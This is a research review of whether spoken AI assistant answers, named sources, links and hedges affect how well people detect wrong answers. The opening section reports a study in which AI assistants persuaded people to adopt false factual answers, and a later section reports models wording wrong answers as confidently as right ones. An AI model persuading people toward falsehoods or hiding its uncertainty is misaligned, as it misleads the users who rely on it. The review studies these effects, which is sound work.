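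Live conversation doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI assistants argued for an answer to a factual question in chats that averaged about six messages. At the end of the session, people adopted the assistant's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true, on questions where they had started out only 21% confident on average. Those assistants were trying to persuade, which an ordinary voice assistant presumably isn't, but the results suggest that being able to ask questions back is a weak safeguard.

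Researchers have begun to run live experiments with spoken language models, but these have studied people's opinions rather than their ability to spot errors. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a model about the merits of feminism. The model argued for one side, argued for the other or took no set position, and even the version with no set position moved people's opinions in favour of feminism. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved, which is some evidence against the idea that a pleasant social partner is persuasive. Everyone used speech, so the experiment can't show whether text would have worked differently.

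In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models changed people's minds in both text and audio, but only 24 people used audio, and they could read a transcript during the conversation. Much larger studies have left out speech. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cautions that spoken conversation differs from text in many respects.

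People also behave differently when they talk to an AI than when they type. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, and covered a wider range of ideas. A user who talks more might happen to ask a question that exposes an error, which participants can't do in experiments with recorded answers.

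A direct test would let people ask their own questions of a live model that makes known errors. Some would hear the answers, and others would read the same words in the same conversational form. Some listeners would also be able to replay the answers. If replaying made them as good as readers at telling right answers from wrong ones, the likely cause would be that speech is fleeting, and an assistant could help by repeating itself. If it didn't, the social explanation would be more plausible.

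Voice systems may also make more errors for listeners to catch. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), a benchmark of 2,931 questions, OpenAI's text model GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points higher than its voice model GPT-realtime. When the researchers had GPT-5 do the reasoning behind a voice system, the gap was still 25 points. OpenAI has since changed the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode, so these figures are out of date. But the voice systems of 2025 gave more wrong answers than the text model did, and people seem to be worse at noticing wrong answers when they listen.

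## Does naming a source aloud change what listeners believe?

Listeners who miss the errors in an answer might still judge it by its source. Gaiser and Utz seem to have tested this most directly. Their listeners believed an answer less when a smart speaker credited a weak source. When it credited a reputable source, they believed the answer no more than when it gave no source. Older research on radio interviews and taped speeches fits parts of this result and conflicts with others.

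### Six answers and three kinds of source

Gaiser and Utz ran two preregistered experiments with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. They told participants that the results would come from a new smart speaker or a new search engine called Yoursearch. One group heard recordings in Alexa's voice, while the other read the same words laid out as a single search result.

Each person got six answers: two about health (such as the dangers of e-cigarettes), two about simple facts (such as the number of bones in the body), and two about what to do in a situation. In each pair, one answer was accurate and the other contained false information. For example, the advice about nosebleeds was accurate, but the advice about meeting a wolf wrongly included feeding it.

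The researchers then randomly assigned each answer a reputable source (an official authority or a public broadcaster), a weak one (a commercial website, a lifestyle magazine or a question-and-answer portal) or none. The answer about feeding the wolf could therefore be attributed to a public broadcaster. Participants largely shared the researchers' view of the sources. In the first experiment, they rated the reputable ones 5.23 out of 7 on average and the weak ones 3.20.

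These are the average credibility ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. The figures for the second experiment are estimates from the published statistical model.

| Source | Voice, exp. 1 | Text, exp. 1 | Voice, exp. 2 | Text, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable | 5.80 | 5.65 | 5.83 | 5.71 |
| None | 5.79 | 5.37 | 5.92 | 5.52 |
| Weak | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.47 | 5.40 |

In the first experiment, leaving out the source lowered the credibility rating of a written answer about as much as naming a weak source did, but it didn't lower the rating of a spoken answer. Naming a weak source lowered the rating of a spoken answer by about 0.4 points, or a third of a standard deviation, which still left it well above the middle of the scale. People found a spoken answer from a weak source about as credible as a written answer with no source.

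### What held up the second time

In the second experiment, listeners again gave lower ratings to answers from weak sources and rated answers with no source at least as highly as those from reputable sources.

Gaiser and Utz report that in the second experiment, readers rated answers from reputable sources 5.60 on average and answers with no source 5.58, so a missing source no longer seemed to bother them. The overall test of whether sources mattered differently in speech and in text was significant in the first experiment (*p* < 0.001) but not in the second (*p* = 0.17). The evidence that listeners treat an answer with no source like one from a reputable source is therefore stronger than the evidence that readers don't.

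The published figures for the second experiment are also inconsistent. The statistical model estimates that a missing source hurt spoken answers 0.28 points less than written ones, a significant difference (*p* = 0.006). The test statistic for a whole interaction can't be smaller than the one for any single comparison within it, so the overall statistic should be at least about 7.5, but the reported value is 3.52. The model also puts the gap between reputable and missing sources at 0.19 points for readers, but the reported averages differ by only 0.02.

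The most likely explanation is that the two results come from different versions of the analysis. The model of source effects used 2,263 ratings, but 398 people rating six answers each should have produced 2,388. Gaiser and Utz have posted their data, so someone could check this fairly easily. Until someone does, it is safer to rely on the overall test and treat the difference between voice and text as unconfirmed.

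One difference between voice and text did appear in both experiments. Answers with no source were more credible when heard than when read, by 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second. Part of that gap is the general advantage of voice, which was about 0.2 points in both.

### Why silence might pass for a good source

Listeners may not notice that a source is missing, which is the explanation Gaiser and Utz lean towards. Their listeners took a source's name into account when they heard one, so they must have known that sources matter, but nothing in a spoken answer signals that a name is missing. Utz notes that listeners may also not ask for a source if they trust the assistant as they would a conversation partner.

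Alternatively, people who aren't told the source may assume a favourable one. Greenberg and Miller found signs of this among readers in *The Effects of Low Credible Sources on Message Acceptance*, a Cold War report for the US Office of Civil Defense. They gave 45 members of a parent-teacher organisation a text arguing for underground schools as protection against nuclear attack. Some first read that the text came from the sales brochure of men facing charges for unethical business practices, while the others learned nothing about its source.

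On a scale of support from 8 to 40, people with no information about the source averaged 27.1, and people who knew about the salesmen averaged 23.9. When asked to rate the source anyway, the first group gave it 5.1 out of 7 for trustworthiness and 5.4 for competence. Greenberg and Miller concluded that these readers had inferred that the author was good because the text was good.

The difference in support falls just short of the usual threshold, although Greenberg and Miller call it significant. Their test statistic (*z* = 1.56) corresponds to a one-tailed *p* of about 0.06. The ratings of the unknown author are more informative. Because the participants were reading, these ratings also suggest that people guess favourably about an unknown source even without hearing a voice, which agrees better with Gaiser and Utz's second experiment than with their first.

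Asking listeners afterwards where an unattributed answer came from would help separate the two explanations. People who hadn't noticed that the source was missing would have no idea or would misremember a name, while people who had assumed the source was a good one would mention something like an official website.

A third possibility is that naming a reputable source added little because listeners already believed the answers. They rated unattributed answers at about 5.8 out of 7, perhaps because the assistant seemed to vouch for them. Naming a source may help more when people initially doubt a claim. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users written messages containing true or false news, with either BBC News or no source attached. Naming the BBC made the messages significantly more credible. A WhatsApp message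 with no source could come from anybody, so naming the BBC adds much more information than it would after a smart speaker has already answered in a confident voice.

Naming a source can also lower average trust. Nieman Lab (2018) reported on a study by Gallup and the Knight Foundation in which people rated news articles on a screen with or without the outlet's name. For articles without pictures, the average trust rating was 3.22 without the name and 3.08 with it. The outlets ranged from the Associated Press to Breitbart, so each reader probably distrusted a few of them. The drop is consistent with distrusted names lowering trust more than trusted names raise it, but an average over all the outlets can't establish that.

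### A random name against a real error

When answers were spoken, the source's name affected credibility ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The table shows how far the ratings fell, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it. These figures are again model estimates, because Gaiser and Utz report identical averages and standard deviations for listeners and readers given accurate answers in the first experiment, which looks like a misprint.

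| What changed | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Weak source instead of reputable | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Inaccurate answer instead of accurate | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.50 |

Readers penalised an error far more than a weak source, while listeners penalised the two about equally. Listeners did this even though the researchers had assigned the sources at random, which made the names useless for judging accuracy. The exact balance depends on the materials, since people would have penalised subtler errors less and more notorious sources more. But both groups got the same errors and names, so the difference between them did not come from different materials.

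Random assignment of sources lets these experiments test whether names affect belief, but it is also the main limit on what they can show about spoken attribution. Because a weak source didn't indicate that an answer was wrong, it couldn't improve discernment unless it affected belief in right and wrong answers differently. Gaiser and Utz analysed sources and accuracy in separate models and don't report whether it did. The experiments show that listeners are sensitive to a source, but not that hearing one makes them better calibrated or more discerning.

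Rating a correct answer lower because it came from a lifestyle magazine was a mistake in the experiment, but trusting such magazines less is probably sensible elsewhere, because they presumably get more wrong than health ministries do.

Suppose an assistant takes 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right answers from weak sources (these shares are invented), and it starts naming every source. If naming a weak source lowers an answer's rating by 0.4 points and naming a good one changes nothing, ratings fall by an average of 0.12 points for wrong answers and 0.04 for right ones. Discernment, the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers, improves by 0.08 points. Listeners in these experiments were about 0.2 points less discerning than readers, so naming every source would make up less than half of that difference. To make up all of it, the percentage of answers that come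 from weak sources would have to be about 50 points higher among wrong answers than among right ones.

Even this small gain depends on the assistant naming its weak sources. If it names only the reputable ones, the attributions will have no effect on listeners' judgment, because they will believe the unattributed answers just as much. A company that wanted its assistant to sound credible would do best not to name the weak sources. Gaiser and Utz warn that without attribution, people may find information from a poor source as credible as information from a good one, and they suggest that smart speakers could always mention the source.

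### Topics people care about, and topics they don't

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, people who care about a topic examine a message's content, while people who don't care rely more on cues such as its source. Many questions people ask smart speakers are idle, so if the model is right, source names should matter a good deal there.

Gaiser and Utz's first experiment supported this prediction for sources. Participants rated how relevant each answer was to their own lives, and the difference between reputable and weak sources was larger for answers they found less relevant, in both speech and text. When they found the topic relevant, they gave high ratings whatever the source. Listeners and readers also differed more in how they treated a missing source when the topic was less relevant, but this result didn't replicate (*p* = 0.69).

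Contrary to the prediction, errors mattered more to people who didn't care about the topic than to people who did. Gaiser and Utz suggest that people took more care over unfamiliar information, or that people who cared about a topic thought they already knew the answer and skimmed it. The timing of the relevance ratings may also explain the result. Participants rated relevance after getting the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is nonsense may well say that it has nothing to do with their life.

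Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, avoided this problem by controlling how relevant the topic was to each listener. They played tapes over headphones to 145 students at the University of Missouri. On every tape, the same man argued that students should have to pass an exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers told half of the students that the change might come the following year, and the other half that it might come in ten years, long after those students would have left. They also told students that the tape was based on a report by either a high-school class or a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor.

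The professor's commission was significantly more persuasive than the high-school class only among students whom the exam wouldn't affect. Students who might have to take it responded mainly to how good the arguments were. If this carries over to voice assistants, a spoken "according to" will have more influence when the question matters little to the person asking.

That condition is doubtful. The students apparently read about the source before the tape began instead of hearing it named, and they were forming an opinion about a policy, not judging a fact. A good argument is also easier to recognise than a correct figure, such as the number of bones in the body. Someone who cares a lot about e-cigarettes but knows no toxicology may have little to go on except the source.

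Petty and colleagues also found that the strength of the arguments affected how students rated the source. On an 11-point scale, students who heard strong arguments rated the source's qualifications at 7.6, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The source's actual credentials made a smaller difference, raising the rating from 5.7 to 6.8. A fluent, plausible answer may therefore lead people to think its source is well qualified, even when they have heard a poor source named.

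### Radio interviews and taped speeches

In another of their experiments, Greenberg and Miller announced the source aloud. They played parents a supposed local radio interview about underground schools. The announcer described the guest either as a professor of nuclear research at Berkeley with many scientific awards, or as a teenager who had written a term paper on fallout shelters and whose father's construction company hoped to build them. Some parents heard this description before the interview and others only at the end.

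When the introduction came before the interview, parents' support for the schools averaged 30.4 if the guest was introduced as a professor and 21.3 if introduced as a teenager. When it came after the interview, the averages were 27.7 for the professor and 28.0 for the teenager, so the guest's identity made almost no difference. Parents who heard no tape averaged 20.3. Greenberg and Miller think that people are on their guard if they know in advance that a source is weak, but that if they find out only at the end, the arguments have already persuaded them.

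This is thin evidence that an assistant should name its source at the start of an answer. The analysis includes only 27 of the 68 people who heard a tape. The researchers left out anyone who hadn't rated the professor as good or the teenager as poor, and they collected those ratings after the interview, so anyone the teenager had impressed would have been excluded. Every version had an introduction, so the experiment can't show whether listeners treat a speaker with no introduction like a good source. An interview also gives listeners much more time to be persuaded by the arguments than a one-sentence answer about nosebleeds does.

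Wider research on speakers who cite sources suggests that citing good ones helps a little. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier studies, compared messages that identified their sources with messages that gave the same information without identifying them. Several of the studies used speeches, and others used written messages. In the 13 comparisons where only the citation of sources differed, covering 2,106 people, the correlation between citing sources and persuasion was 0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in people's responses.

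A correlation of that size would equal roughly 0.18 points on Gaiser and Utz's scale. Their estimates for readers have a margin of error of about 0.15 points either way, and the margin for listeners is probably similar, so one experiment could easily have missed most of such a benefit. Unattributed answers did slightly better than reputable ones the second time, which is evidence against a benefit of that size, but a gain of a few hundredths of a point is still possible.

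Nearly all the sources in the meta-analysis were ones people were likely to respect. The few studies that used poor sources had conflicting results. Luchok and McCroskey's 1978 results suggested that citing poor sources was worse than citing none, and Gaiser and Utz later found the same with voice. But in Cronin's 1972 experiment, citing low-credibility sources was more persuasive than citing none.

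*Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* describes two ways a citation might work. People may examine the source, in which case a poor one should make the argument less persuasive. Or they may take the presence of any source as a sign that the argument is sound, in which case even a poor one should help. Gaiser and Utz's listeners evidently noticed which source was named, since naming a lifestyle magazine did worse than naming no source. This is mildly encouraging, because listeners who were reassured by any "according to" would be very easy to mislead.

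Researchers studying radio news have mostly looked at which kinds of source people believe, not whether naming a source helps them judge what they hear. In *Who said that?*, Baksh, Fisher and Magee (2022) had 900 Americans judge radio news in which the source was a journalist or an outside expert, and a man or a woman. Both differences affected what people thought of the source and of the message. The researchers described this as one of the first studies of its kind.

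An expert on the radio usually speaks in their own voice, but an assistant reads out every source in the same voice. Lab Manager's *What Makes Someone Believe or Reject Science?* describes research led by the psychologist Eryn Newman, in which people listened to scientists presenting their work. Poor sound made people less likely to believe the work, whoever the scientist was, and announcing the scientists' credentials in radio clips didn't make up for it. Synthetic speech is nearly always clear, so even a weak source benefits from good sound when an assistant reads it out.

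### Tests with newer AI voices

Few experiments appear to have tested spoken source names with the AI voices of 2025 and 2026. Gaiser continued this research in a doctoral thesis, which she defended in March 2026. IWM, the Tübingen institute where she and Utz worked, summarises the thesis in *Hearing is Believing?* (2026). Users in her research liked the convenience of smart speakers and rarely questioned the answers. She suggests that interactive functions for checking answers might help.

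In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), the nearest recent experiment with audio, participants judged whether speech was real or synthetic, and some saw a written label stating that the clip came from a trusted origin. The experiment didn't test whether naming a source aloud changes what listeners believe, because the label was not spoken and applied to the recording rather than the speaker's claims. A listener could correctly judge that a recording of a minister was genuine without knowing whether the minister was right.

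Research on how AI systems present their sources has mostly been about screens. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) compared four layouts for source links in conversational search, none of which has an equivalent in speech. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that showing supporting passages from sources raised trust in written answers to factual or technical questions, but that people largely ignored the passages when questions were subjective. The kind of question may matter in speech too. Gaiser and Utz's six answers were all about facts or practical advice, so their study provides little evidence about subjective questions, such as which of two films is better.

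They also don't cover a live conversation, in which a listener could ask "Who says so?" and get a name. Gaiser and Utz's participants heard recordings and had nothing else to do. Gaiser and Utz point out that people at home often talk to a smart speaker while they are busy with something else. A parent treating a child's nosebleed may hear the advice but miss the name of the magazine it came from, in which case even a weak source wouldn't lower their belief in it.

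## What do written citations do that spoken ones cannot?

If a listener misses a source's name in a spoken answer, it is gone, but a written citation stays on the screen, usually as a link. The link may reassure people who never open it, and opening it may show that the answer is wrong. A spoken name could also reassure people, but it can't help them discover an error unless they find the source themselves. The experiments that help separate these effects all used written AI answers, so applying their results to speech is an inference.

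### Reassurance from links that people don't open

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers without links, and another saw the same text with Google's links. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

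The links probably did raise trust, but only by 0.09 points, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the main analysis, the probability of such a result by chance was below 0.001, but that analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also shuffled people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone produced a difference that large, and this test gave a *p*-value of 0.03.

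Bad links worked about as well as good ones. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was only 0.02 points lower, which could easily be chance. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw, and even there a bad link made no clear difference. (The researchers changed only one link per answer and left any others alone, so this doesn't show how people would react to a list made up entirely of invented sources.)

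Another mistake came from Google itself, whose answer about fighting inflation included remedies for deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised trust in that answer too.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The researchers cut each answer to at most three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the mouse was over it. Some participants got addresses that a web search had found for the answer, while others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

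On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant. Written answers can hold many more sources than spoken ones. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Google's AI answers to medical questions list 8.5 sources on average when they list any. If one citation reassures people as much as five, a voice assistant that has time to name only one source may be nearly as reassuring as a written answer that lists several.

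Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower than that. This leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

The 0.27-point gap is hard to explain because a random citation looks exactly like a relevant one until someone moves the mouse over it, and people did that for only about 10% of the answers with citations. Trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to produce the whole gap. But trust in the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. If so, random citations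 may have reassured people more than the analysis suggests.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found that source icons had a smaller reassuring effect than either of these teams reported. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, maths or medicine. Some screenshots included source icons, some showed how confident the chatbot was, and some had neither. People did not judge answers with source icons to be significantly more accurate than answers with neither. Links don't work in a screenshot, though, so people may have had little reason to notice the icons.

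One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link might reassure because it makes it seem that the AI had done research. A spoken "according to" could give the same impression.

### Colours that mark uncertain claims

Li and Aral also tested highlighting, which can signal uncertainty visually, as a hedge does in speech. Orange marked statements for which Google had supposedly found conflicting content or nothing relevant, and green marked those for which it had found similar content. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than links raised it.

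They conclude that showing an AI's confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. However, people in the experiment saw either both colours or only orange, never only green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange than with both. If people saw the two versions about equally often, these figures imply that nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only answers and that showing both colours had almost no effect.

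The orange highlighting marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online, so some loss of trust may have been justified. But the experiment didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the highlighting helped people tell them apart. The highlighting also made people spend about five seconds less on each answer, which is a poor sign if the purpose was to make them look more closely.

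### Why people who check trust less

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, not reading the page. People did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, and 83 of the 197 people who had citations did it at least once.

This doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because people chose when to check. Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues expected this, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means ceasing to monitor them. An irrelevant address may also have made people doubt the answer, or sceptical people may both check more and give lower ratings.

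After people checked a random citation, their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall significantly, which suggests that what they found had little lasting effect. Perhaps they didn't recognise that the address was irrelevant, or they blamed that citation rather than the chatbot. To measure the effect of checking itself, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to open the sources.

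### When sources help people choose the right answer

Clickable sources can help people reject wrong answers, according to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about half does). For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, and then answered it themselves.

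Each of Theta's answers was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links. Each person saw all eight combinations. The links were real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. The researchers asked people not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only way to check the answers.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is discernment, the gap between the two.

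| What Theta gave | Theta was right | Theta was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap is negative without sources because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

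Adding sources improved the gap by 16.2 points without an explanation and by 7.6 points with one. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to ordinary use. Explanations alone made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Even with sources, people went along with most of the wrong answers.

People opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that included sources. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People again chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be due to the kind of person who clicks. But Kim and colleagues assigned the sources themselves at random, so the improvement in the table is causal, unlike Ding and colleagues' result on checking.

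Much of the improvement plausibly came from people opening the sources. Forty-five people wrote that they disagreed with Theta when the sources contradicted it. When Theta gave no explanation, people spent about half a minute longer on its wrong answers if it gave sources than if it didn't, but only about 11 seconds longer on its right ones.

Sources may also have helped people who didn't click on them. When Theta was wrong, people who had sources but left them closed were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for people who had no sources. That difference could be chance. If it is real, the web addresses may have helped, since they were visible in full, or the presence of sources may have prompted people to think harder. Only the second effect could also occur when a source is named aloud.

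### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Li and Aral found that links raised trust whether or not the links were any good, while Kim and colleagues found that links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Much of the apparent conflict arises because Li and Aral collected ratings, while Kim and colleagues mainly looked at which answer people gave.

Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, which look much more like Li and Aral's. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43. Sources thus made Theta's wrong answers look better supported, even though they made people less likely to adopt those answers. From the ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that sources only reassure people.

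The tasks also differed. Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose between two answers, one of which was correct. Li and Aral's participants rated summaries, mostly of disputed policy questions, and didn't have to decide anything, so they had less reason to open a link.

The two experiments also differed in what people could learn from a link. Li and Aral changed the links but never the text, so someone who clicked on a broken link would learn that the citation was bad, but saw the same answer as people with a working link. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, someone who opened a page about South America's population could find the figures that settled the question. Kim and colleagues expect broken or worthless links wouldn't have helped, and might have made things worse by making Theta look more trustworthy.

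So links improve discernment when they lead to good evidence and people open them. For people who don't open them, seeing a citation is useful only if answers with citations are more likely to be accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. Among six chatbots instructed to cite their sources for news questions, those that cited more often weren't clearly more accurate. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a strong relationship, and the comparison doesn't show whether a particular chatbot cites more when it is right.

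### How often people open a source

People rarely open the sources cited in AI answers during everyday searching. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked a panel of people's web browsing, found that they clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with a Google AI summary. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. People were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result when there was a summary (8% of visits) than when there wasn't (15%).

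Chatbot users click references more in experiments, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people engaged most with ChatGPT's references of the chatbots tested, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Most people were satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were less accurate.

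Changing the layout attracts more attention to sources without producing many more clicks. He and Liu asked 394 people to talk to a chatbot about a disputed topic, such as universal health care, and then write a short essay using credible information. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts:

| Layout | Times people moved the mouse over a source | Clicks on a source |
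|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 (highest) |
| Card that appears under the mouse | 5.2 | 0.32 (lowest) |
| List below the answer | 26.7 | Between these |
| Sidebar next to the text | 24.0 | Between these |

These are averages per person for a session that typically lasted about 18 minutes. Most people never opened a source. Some of the mouse movements over the list and sidebar may have been accidental, because those layouts kept the source cards on the screen. The layout with the fewest clicks showed a preview when people hovered, which may have given them all the information they wanted. Reading a preview is still a small check, because it can show that a source is old or irrelevant, and a spoken name gives much less of that information.

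People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, 947 said they checked AI answers some of the time, 14 said always and 39 said never. Reviewing the AI's own sources was one of the most common methods they mentioned. The survey and the browsing data can both be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully say "some of the time". One of the team's interviewees said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush.

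Kim and colleagues' figure of 26% is therefore likely to be well above the everyday click rate, because their participants faced hard questions, had three links in front of them and had no other way to look anything up. The click rate affects estimates of how much is lost when citations are spoken. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were 12.8 points more accurate than people who didn't. If opening a source accounts for that whole difference, it would save about one person in 30 from a wrong answer at the experiment's click rate, but only about one in 800 at a click rate of 1%.

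### What people do when there is nothing to open

Many written chatbot answers, like spoken ones, mention an authority but offer no link. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections of real conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Attribution language appeared in 31.9% of answers, and a written-out web address appeared in 1.33%.

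The real ratio is probably lower. In a small manual check, only about two thirds of the phrases the software had flagged as attributions actually were, and correcting for this alone lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also be missing sources that users saw on screen. In Perplexity's records, for example, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

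Users questioned 28.7% of the checkable answers in their next message. Biswas and Lin distinguish checking, such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", from challenging, in which the user disputes the answer or offers a correction. They counted everything else as accepting, even if the user looked the answer up without telling the chatbot.

Answers that contained attributions drew slightly more questions than those that did not, whereas we would expect fewer if attributions simply reassured people. After adjusting for topic, answer length and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.18 times as high when an answer invoked an authority, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.07 times as high. For answers with a web address, the corresponding figures from a rougher analysis were 1.73 and 1.86.

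This doesn't mean that attributions make people suspicious. Chatbots may mention sources more often when a question is disputed, and users who care about evidence may ask for sources and then keep questioning the answer. Users can also use a web address to dispute the answer. The records don't include clicks, so they can't show whether people who challenged an answer had read its source first.

People could ask "What is your source?" just as easily by voice. The 28.7% can't be compared directly with the 1% of visits in which people clicked on a source, because Biswas and Lin's data don't include users who left after reading an answer. It does show that people who stay in a conversation often question what they read. However, the reply to such a question comes from the same system that made the claim, so it can't independently confirm the claim. In conversations with at least five checkable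 exchanges, the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers, while many others questioned few or none.

### From the link to the loudspeaker

Listeners mostly can't check an answer against a spoken citation the way readers can with a written one. If spoken citations still made answers more believable, they would be worse than links, because people would believe wrong answers more without being able to find the errors. But the evidence that they do is weak, since Gaiser and Utz's listeners believed an answer no more when a reputable source was named than when no source was named.

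That result may reflect how small the effect of citations is. If naming a source aloud raised belief only as much as Li and Aral's links did, Gaiser and Utz would probably not have detected the increase.

Another possibility is that links reassure people by letting them check an answer, even if nobody does. This is part of Ding and colleagues' theory. A spoken name is much harder to check, so it might provide little of that reassurance. In that case, naming a source aloud would do less harm than a bad link on a screen, but also less good than an accurate one.

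Readers may also expect links more than listeners expect to hear sources named. Twenty-nine of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called the lack of links a red flag. If written citations raise trust partly because readers mark down answers without them, spoken citations would have less effect, because people are used to hearing answers with no source.

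Researchers could separate these explanations by playing the same right and wrong answers to three groups. One would hear no source, another would hear a name, and the last would hear the name and get a link on their phone. If the link raised belief even among people who had no chance to open it before rating the answers, the offer of a way to check would be reassuring them. If the name alone raised belief just as much, spoken citations would reassure people even without a link.

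Links are worth more than the everyday click rates suggest. The average listener may lose little without one, but the people who open a source are often those with the most doubt or the most at stake, such as someone about to take a medicine. Links also protect people who never click, because others can use them to find errors and warn everyone else. CBC's journalists gave such a warning when Gemini credited CBC without linking to it.

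## Do hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A voice assistant can't speak a link, but it can say "I'm not sure" as easily as a chatbot can write it. Like any cue, a hedge should help most when it comes with wrong answers and listeners respond to it. People respond to hedges, at least in writing. The bigger problem is that models often give wrong answers without hedging.

### How well hedges track errors

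Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured this directly. They collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and used them to train a small program that scores how confident an answer's wording sounds. They then used the program to score language models' written answers to factual questions.

The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Each figure is the chance that a right answer was worded more confidently than a wrong one.

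| Set of questions | Ordinary answers | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 60% | 74% |
| PopQA | 57% | 67% | 79% |

SimpleQA is very hard, and GPT-5 mini got only about 20% of it right. Its good score there may be largely due to outright refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence. On NQ-Open, where the model got nearly 60% right, the wording of its ordinary answers was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked much better, so its ordinary sentences left out information it had about its own reliability. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap with older models.

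An instruction to hedge helped on all three sets, but the wording was still a poor guide to how likely an answer was to be right. On SimpleQA, the confidence it conveyed was off by an average of 34 percentage points, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

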